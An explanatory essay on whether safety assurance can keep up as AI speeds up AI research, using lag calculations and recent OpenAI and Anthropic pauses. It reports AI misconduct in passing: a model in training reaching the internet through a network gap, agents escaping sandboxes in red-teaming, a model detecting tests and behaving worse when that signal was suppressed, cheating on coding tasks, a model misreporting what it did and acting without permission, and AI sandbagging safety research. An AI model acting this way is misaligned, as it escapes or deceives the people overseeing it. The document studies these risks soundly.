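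The two laws don't contradict each other. *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law and Gustafson's Law* explains that they seem to conflict because they measure the part that doesn't speed up differently. Amdahl's law uses that part's share of the total time before the speed-up, and Gustafson's uses its share afterwards. In the 10.9-day process, people account for 92% of the time, and putting that share into Gustafson's formula gives a speed-up of 9.2, the same as Amdahl's.

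The developer can therefore either do the same assurance about nine times faster or take as long as before and do 100 times as much automated work. If the extra work consists of tests that resemble real use, and the model passes them all, the upper bound on its failure rate becomes 100 times lower. Other kinds of work bring smaller gains. *Speeding Up Parallel Processing* (1988) warns against confusing the amount of work with the size of the problem, because work often grows faster than size. For example, an analyst who checks every pair of features can cover only ten times as many features with 100 times as much work.

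Gustafson's more optimistic result also requires the human work to stay constant as the automated work grows. Suppose people spend five of their ten days reading transcripts that a judge model has flagged. With 100 times as many tests and the same fraction flagged, the reading would take 500 days. The developer could cap the number of transcripts people read, but might then miss problems that the judge underrated.

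### Doing steps early or leaving them out

People can do some of their work before the model finishes training. Suppose the ten days of human work consist of three to prepare tests, four to interpret results and three to decide whether the model is safe enough. If people prepare the tests during training, and two people share the interpretation, the lag falls from 10.9 days to 5.9. People do as much work as before, but less of it delays the model. The three days of deciding are harder to move earlier, because the decision depends on the results.

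OpenAI has moved some of its safety work earlier and now requires stronger evidence of aligned behavior throughout training. This could shorten the lag in the same way, as long as the findings still apply to the finished model.

Skipping a step saves even more time, but the developer needs good reason to think it is unnecessary. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested reviewers on drafts that contained a wrong figure 30% of the time. When the reviewers knew the true rate, they looked something up in all 40 reviews, and no wrong figure reached the client. When they had been told the rate was 3%, they looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews, and a wrong figure got through in 22.5% of reviews. Checking less saved 21 minutes per draft but added an average of 135 minutes of work later, assuming each error took 600 minutes to fix. The reviewers appear to have been language models, so the numbers may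 not apply to people.

The paper recommends applying the rule of three before skipping review. To accept an error rate of 1%, a developer would first need about 300 consecutive error-free checks. A software company that handles thousands of changes a month could do these quickly. But some assurance steps, such as deciding whether a model crosses a safety threshold, happen only about once per model. A developer that releases ten models a year would need 30 years to collect 300 cases.

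He and colleagues advise companies to decide in advance which changes may go through without human review, and to track the code that people no longer read. A developer could do the same with assurance steps, so that nobody drops one just because the queue is long. A developer could also reduce the amount of incoming work. A software developer's blog post, *the final bottleneck*, describes Pi, an open-source project that automatically closes pull requests from anyone who is not already trusted.

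### Whether people will still be needed for a tenth of the work

The tenfold ceiling on speedup in the original example holds only as long as ten of the 100 days of work need people. If AI systems learned to do nine of those ten days of work, the ceiling would rise to a hundredfold. The remaining human work is mostly judgment, so it matters how quickly AI judgment is improving.

Anthropic looked at 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour. It showed Claude models only the work up to that point and asked them what to do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session turned out, compared their suggestions with what the researcher had done. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, had the better suggestion 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview reached 64% in April 2026.

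This is fast progress, but Anthropic had chosen moments when the researcher made a poor choice. In another 127 cases where the researcher's next step was already good, the models did better only about 20% of the time. To hand over a decision, a developer needs a model that improves on people's bad choices without spoiling their good ones, and these results suggest that the models could not yet do this reliably.

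*Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a position paper at ICML 2026 (a leading machine learning conference), argues that better AI judgment would not be enough because the main bottleneck is structural barriers rather than intelligence. In the paper's view, useful automation depends on building institutional capacity. The paper criticizes the assumption that AI capability limits alignment research, and that research will therefore speed up as AI becomes more capable and more dangerous. Some forecasters have concluded from this assumption that most alignment work will happen in a critical period of six to 12 months.

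Some delays in assurance come from decisions that an organization has to make, and those decisions can take just as long when the analysis is instant. A more capable agent doesn't give an outside auditor access to a model, and it would not have given OpenAI's Superalignment team the compute that the company had promised.

The code review study gives the argument some support. The company let its developers use AI coding tools without token limits, but careful review remained slow because the number of reviewers had not grown as fast as the number of changes. Yet the same company reorganized its review process around automated tools within months, so institutions can sometimes change quickly. As a result of that reorganization, people read a much smaller share of the code.

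## Does the lag stay fixed, grow or close when AI speeds up AI research?

The AI systems that speed up assurance also speed up the research that produces new models. A developer can therefore assure each model faster than the last and still fall further behind, because the next model arrives sooner too.

A simple calculation shows when this happens. Suppose assuring a model takes *H* days of work that only people can do, followed by *M* days of work that AI systems can take over, and that a new model arrives every *G* days. If AI does its part *s* times faster and models arrive *r* times as often, then:

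*Lag in days* = *H* + *M*/*s*

*Lag in generations* = *r*(*H* + *M*/*s*) / *G*

A generation here is the time between one model and the next. The table uses invented figures, with *s* = 10 and *r* = 4.

| | Before automation | After automation |
|---|---|---|
| Human work (*H*) | 30 days | 30 days |
| Automatable work (*M*, then *M*/*s*) | 60 days | 6 days |
| Lag | 90 days | 36 days |
| Time between models (*G*, then *G*/*r*) | 120 days | 30 days |
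| Lag in generations | 0.75 | 1.2 |

The lag in days falls by more than half. But the developer used to finish assuring each model 30 days before the next one arrived, and now it finishes six days after the next one arrives. By then its staff may already be using the newer model, perhaps to build its successor.

Faster AI analysts can make up for only some of this. If models arrive twice as often, the automated work has to become four times faster to keep the lag at 0.75 generations. If they arrive 2.5 times as often, it has to become ten times faster, and at 2.9 times, 58 times faster. Once models arrive three times as often, no finite speed is enough, because the 30 days of human work alone fill three quarters of the 40 days between models. The limit is *r* = (*H* + *M*)/*H*, which is also the largest speed-up that Amdahl's law allows for the assurance.

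The lag grows if one team handles one model at a time. The team spends 36 days on each model while a new one arrives every 30, so each model waits six days longer than the one before. By the tenth model, the total lag is 90 days, as long as before automation, but 90 days now spans three generations of models. The developer could avoid this queue without a second team if the team started on the next model while AI systems finished the last one, but the team would then have no spare time.

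Counting the lag in model generations can mislead, because some new models are only minor updates, but measuring it by growth in capability gives a similar answer. *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* (Lermen, 2026) combines two estimates: the computing power available to AI developers doubles about every seven months, and better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given performance about every eight months. Together, these trends double "effective compute" every 3.7 months. At that rate, effective compute grows 1.7-fold during a 90-day lag. If progress became four times faster, it would grow 2.4-fold during a 36-day lag.

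### When the automated work grows too

The calculation so far assumes that every model needs the same amount of automated work. If a method instead uses a fixed share of each model's training compute, and the developer's stock of chips grows as fast as its training runs, the method still takes six days on each new model.

A method whose compute grows faster than training compute takes longer on each new model. When training compute grows fivefold, the hypothetical method that examines every pair of units needs about 11 times as much compute. It then takes about 2.2 times as long as on the previous model, even if the computing cluster has also grown fivefold. The next table starts from the 36-day lag, with a new model still arriving every 30 days.

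| Model | Automated work | Lag | Lag in generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 days | 36 days | 1.2 |
| 2 | 13 days | 43 days | 1.4 |
| 3 | 30 days | 60 days | 2.0 |
| 4 | 67 days | 97 days | 3.2 |

By the fourth model, the computation takes more than twice as long as the human work, and hiring more people would not help much. The developer would have to check a sample of pairs or find a better algorithm, as researchers did when they wrote sparse kernels for dictionary learning. AI systems may be good at finding such algorithms, because a program's speed is easy to measure.

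The human work can grow as well. Lermen estimates that 10,000 AI researchers, each writing 1,000 tokens a second, would produce about a trillion tokens a day. A thousand full-time readers could read about 100 million words a day, or roughly one part in 10,000 of that output. If the number of AI researchers grew in line with global computing capacity, the share they could read would fall to about one part in a million after four years.

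Despite these figures, the human work need not grow a hundredfold. In the saboteur test, Bowman found the culprits by reading only the transcripts that scored worst. But the less people read, the more they depend on whatever chose the transcripts. Lermen adds that people tend to stop double-checking an automated process after its first few results are right. The human work would then take less time only because people were no longer doing it properly.

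### Which evidence the developer has to wait for

A developer usually gathers several kinds of evidence at once. Suppose automated red-teaming takes two days, circuit analysis takes 20, and an uplift trial takes 57, as long as the laboratory sessions in the biology trial. If the developer requires all three, the lag is 57 days, and making the red-teaming ten times faster would not shorten it. If any one of them were enough, the developer could use the fastest, and the lag might be only two days.

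Much depends on what counts as adequate evidence. One kind of evidence can replace another only if it would have revealed the same problem. Written biology tests could not have replaced the laboratory trial, because anyone relying on them would have expected AI to help novices much more than it did. Anthropic has a better reason to skip some uplift trials, because it has already examined a stronger model. A developer in a hurry may wrongly judge a method adequate because it is quick.

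OpenAI's rules combine the two approaches. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, 2025) sets two thresholds for capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches the "High" threshold must have sufficient safeguards before deployment, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. OpenAI published a separate framework for its legal duties in May 2026 and said that the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026).

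OpenAI assesses models under this framework with in-depth reviews and automated tests that can keep up with frequent updates, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. OpenAI may adjust the framework's requirements if another company releases a high-risk model without comparable protections, as long as the overall level of risk does not rise.

A model must pass a safety review at each stage. Reviewers judge whether its protections are sufficient in combination, and one protection can partly make up for another. During training, when OpenAI is less certain of a model's alignment, it relies more on sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments) and monitoring. Alignment matters more as the model gains wider access.

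Some protections have become compulsory since the attack on Hugging Face, which convinced OpenAI not to rely on sandboxes alone. For Astra, OpenAI added a mandatory alignment test before wider use inside the company. But the review seems to be the hardest requirement to automate, because someone has to judge whether a given mix of evidence is enough.

### Does capability research gain more from automation?

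Some steps in developing a new model are also hard for AI to speed up, such as building data centers, waiting for experiments and deciding what to build. Suppose these steps take up some of the 120 days between models, and AI speeds up the rest of development as much as it speeds up assurance. The calculation for assurance stays the same, with 30 of its 90 days hard to automate.

| Days of development that resist automation | Lag in generations, with the rest 10 times faster | Lag in generations, with the rest instant |
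|---|---|---|
| 12 of 120 | 1.6 | 2.5 |
| 40 of 120 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 60 of 120 | 0.55 | 0.5 |

The lag stays at 0.75 generations if the same share of development and assurance, here a third, cannot be automated. It grows if development is easier to automate than assurance, and shrinks if development is harder.

Lermen argues that capability research is easier to automate than safety research, for three reasons. The first is that capability research has clear measures of success, which agents can use to tell whether an idea worked. For example, the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, rose from around 20% in 2024 to over 85% by early 2026. Researchers have no comparable score for whether a model is honest or would accept correction.

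His second reason is that a model may recognize a test and behave better during it. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview mentioned being tested in about 1% of transcripts, but probes of its internal activity detected signs that it suspected a test in 29%. When researchers suppressed that internal signal, the model behaved somewhat worse. Lermen argues that a model cannot fake high ability in the same way, because it has to actually solve the problem.

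Finally, alignment research involves conceptual questions that capability research can avoid. For example, researchers have to decide what a system should do when people with authority over it give conflicting instructions in a high-stress situation.

The contrast is less sharp than Lermen suggests. Models can cheat on capability tests too, as Claude Opus 4.7 often did when given impossible coding tasks. Carlsmith, the philosopher who thinks people can check most automated safety research, points out that capability research does not always have a quick score either. When researchers train models for long tasks or choose which expensive experiments to run, their work looks more like ordinary science.

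Some safety work also has clear feedback. OpenAI assigns teams of its strongest models to break out of the sealed environments in which it trains new ones. An agent either reaches the internet or it doesn't, so this kind of red-teaming should benefit from automation about as much as capability research does. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes the agents' findings, including escapes from hardened virtual machines and new routes to the internet. More capable models should make better attackers, and OpenAI expects models to do most of its security work soon.

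Lermen's argument is strongest for the work humans still do: deciding whether a test is realistic, what a strange result means, and whether all the evidence together is enough. Agents did well when Chen and colleagues gave them benchmarks for bad behavior, but badly when Kirgis and colleagues gave them open questions. If assurance involves more open questions than capability research does, the lag, measured in model generations, will tend to grow.

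Carlsmith describes the same problem as a race between two feedback loops. In one, AI systems help build more capable AI systems. In the other, they help people make AI safer by doing alignment research and improving risk evaluation, cooperation between organizations and government policy. He thinks the safety loop must either outpace the capability loop or restrain it at every stage. If developers could use AI labor only for capabilities, human safety researchers would have to keep up with huge numbers of faster AI researchers.

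He also worries that, however easily people can measure success, an AI system with hidden aims could do its best on capability research and withhold good ideas from safety research. The developer might see slow progress on safety and conclude that the problems were hard.

### How often could new models arrive?

The value of *r* is at least as uncertain as the human share. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Tom Cunningham and eight other economists, tries to measure how strongly improvements in AI lead to further improvements. It breaks this feedback into separate effects, such as the effect of more capable models on how fast researchers find better algorithms. In a METR (2026) note on the paper, two of the economists call that effect the most uncertain.

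An acceleration could stall if developers ran short of data, experiments, or compute for training and running models. AI systems might also improve more at research than at other things. The two authors do not find the evidence for any of these limits overwhelming, and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They call the paper's numerical estimates "very loose" and a first draft, so the estimates do not yet provide a reliable value of *r*.

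Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* that automating research can offset the tendency for new ideas to become harder to find, because progress in one field helps others and higher output pays for more research. In a simple simulation with full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere, growth became explosive within six years. They found that bottlenecks did not prevent explosive growth if task automation advanced fast enough.

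If AI research kept accelerating, the time needed to achieve a given gain in capability would keep shrinking. Any fixed amount of human work per model, even one day, would eventually take longer than the time between models. Developers would have to keep reducing the human work or limit how fast new models arrive.

### Competing for the same chips and people

Carlsmith lists underinvestment as one way automated safety research could fail even if AI systems were capable of doing it. A developer can use the same chips to run AI analysts or to train the next model, so safety work may not get enough compute. OpenAI's Superalignment team, for example, reportedly never received the compute it was promised.

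The next calculation shows how much giving automated assurance a larger share of compute could help. It assumes that assurance takes six days with 10% of the compute, that the other 90% produces a new model every 30 days, and that each process's speed is proportional to its compute.

| Share of compute for assurance | Automated work | Time between models | Lag in generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 12 days | 28 days | 1.5 |
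| 10% | 6 days | 30 days | 1.2 |
| 20% | 3 days | 34 days | 0.98 |
| 40% | 1.5 days | 45 days | 0.7 |

Doubling assurance's share of compute from 10% to 20% reduces the lag about equally by speeding up assurance and by slowing research. Doubling it again shortens assurance by only a day and a half, so nearly all the benefit comes from slower research. The developer would need to use about 36% of its compute for assurance to return the lag to 0.75 generations. The real figure could be higher, because research also depends on human work and might slow by less than the cut in its compute.

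OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives the clearest published figure for how much compute safety takes. It estimates that monitoring uses about 20% as much compute as the model use it covers, though the amount varies a lot. Simple detectors check the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to AI investigators, which use more compute. Since the compute needed grows with use, monitoring should be able to keep up as long as OpenAI is willing to provide that compute.

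People still have to respond to the most serious alerts, and they are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The amount of this work depends on how often such alerts occur, not on how many models OpenAI develops, so one badly behaved model could create more of it than several well-behaved ones.

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI also had to move its research into more secure environments. It moved safety and alignment work first and left much of the work on Astra paused. This gave safety priority for a scarce resource, but the order in which projects restart is weak evidence of the share of compute that safety work normally receives.

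Developers can shift people as well as chips to safety work. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff, mostly from training and running models, to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. In November it was moving more than 100 others, including senior technical leaders. These moves add people to the part of safety work that needs humans and take them away from capability research. How much this shortens the lag depends partly on whether the people moved have the right skills.

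### What OpenAI's pauses achieved

A developer can also wait longer between new models. In the original example, with the automated work ten times faster, waiting 48 days instead of 30 would bring the lag back to 0.75 generations. To get the same lag with a new model every 30 days, the developer would have to cut the human work from 30 days to 16.5.

OpenAI slowed its training twice in the summer and autumn of 2026. In August it announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and error, with rewards for success) on its latest models intended for release. It also kept its largest planned run on hold while it tested its safeguards and trained on a smaller scale. It took these steps because of the Hugging Face attack and early evidence that Astra might have reached the Critical threshold in cybersecurity.

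The second pause followed an incident on September 20, in which a model in training used a gap in OpenAI's network settings to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report. The company has since built a "control room" that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of being told to.

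A single pause gives assurance teams time to catch up, but does not change how often models arrive afterwards. If a queue grows by six days with each model, an 11-day pause makes up the delay from fewer than two models. OpenAI also paused evaluation in September, so some assurance work must have stopped too. The pauses may have done more lasting good by letting engineers fix the training environments that every later model would use.

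The decision to shelve GPT‑6.1 Astra was different, because OpenAI had tested the model and disliked the results. Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes a Wall Street Journal report in which Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was less honest with users than GPT‑6 Astra about what it had and had not done. She said it was also more likely to push ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe.

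This is good evidence that OpenAI's tests can find a problem in time to stop a release, less than a month after the previous model came out. It is weaker evidence that development slowed down. OpenAI hopes to use the same base model for further training runs, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, described the decision as part of the normal course of business. Canceling a release makes customers wait longer for a new model, but the company may have its next internal model just as soon.

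### Requiring a safety case before training continues

On September 28, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed a more permanent way to slow AI development, by requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. Ideally the documents would be safety cases, though OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

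The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* summarizes the guidelines. AI agents and people would check the training data for tasks that reward cheating. Developers would track how often a model recognizes that it is being tested, and set levels at which training must stop. They would also use snapshots of the model to attack the sandbox, repair any weaknesses, and keep tamper-proof records of what agents do. The guidelines do not cover use of the model after training, inside or outside the company.

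Several senior managers would review each safety case, and any one of them could veto the run, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. In their performance reviews, managers responsible for training would also answer for the safety case and any incidents. A run would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert in time.

Such a rule would connect the speed of development to the speed of assurance. Suppose, as an extreme case, that a developer had to finish 36 days of assurance on one model before starting 30 days of training on the next. A new model would then arrive every 66 days, and the lag would be 0.55 generations. The lag could never exceed one generation, however much AI sped up training. The documents OpenAI proposes would probably take less time to prepare than full assurance, so the real delay would be shorter.

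The rule would also give a developer a strong reason to speed up its safety work, because every day saved would bring the next model closer. The same incentive could lead managers to accept a weaker case. The vetoes and performance reviews are meant to counter this, but they depend on managers in the same company, who may all want the next model soon.

### Anthropic's delay and the waiting period

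In September, Amodei (2026) called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for the whole industry to slow the growth of capabilities "so that risk prevention has time to keep up". On November 30 he announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. He gave improving security and alignment as the main reasons and said that no incident caused the delay (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

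Six weeks is a long time in this competition. Amodei says that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Anthropic has announced only one such delay. If every model in the example were delayed by six weeks, a new one would arrive every 72 days instead of every 30, and the 36-day lag would be only half a generation.

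Its other measure does apply to every model that advances the frontier. For 14 days after training one, Anthropic will not use the model for research on making future models more capable, though it may use it for safety work. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei wants a law that would make this wait 60 to 90 days at first for much more capable models and let a qualified agency extend it.

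Such a wait could temporarily reverse Lermen's asymmetry, because the strongest model would speed up safety research before it sped up capability research. Whether the wait is long enough depends on the lag. If assurance takes 36 days, a 14-day wait would end with 22 days of work left, while a 60-day wait would leave 24 days to fix any problems.

Outsiders cannot easily check whether a company has slowed down. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that only Anthropic knows when it had planned to start pretraining, and that the company decides which research counts as safety work. Anthropic also kept releasing models in the meantime, including two in November. Tech Trenches still believes that Anthropic delayed something, because the company reported a delay of more than a month in its stock market prospectus, where a false statement would carry legal risk.

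Both companies want rules that also apply to their competitors. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* says the September pause came at "a real competitive cost", and that OpenAI often does not know whether other developers follow comparable standards. It proposes a series of capability thresholds that developers could pass only after demonstrating sufficient safeguards. Capability would be measured mainly by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. At the first threshold, developers would mainly have to show that people can still monitor the model. Amodei also favors capability thresholds but has not proposed values for them.

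Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that these measures are far too small. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, even if AI speeds up safety research. Since the American lead over China is much shorter than that, he thinks such a long slowdown would probably require an international agreement. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try to negotiate one. Amodei considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build the most powerful AI first.

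They disagree partly about how much human work remains. The lag calculation assumes that people know how to assure a model and need, say, 30 days to do it. Lifland does not think anyone is within a year or two of knowing, with high confidence, how to align a superintelligent system. If he is right, *H* for such a system includes research nobody has done yet, and a 90-day waiting period would often end before that research was finished.
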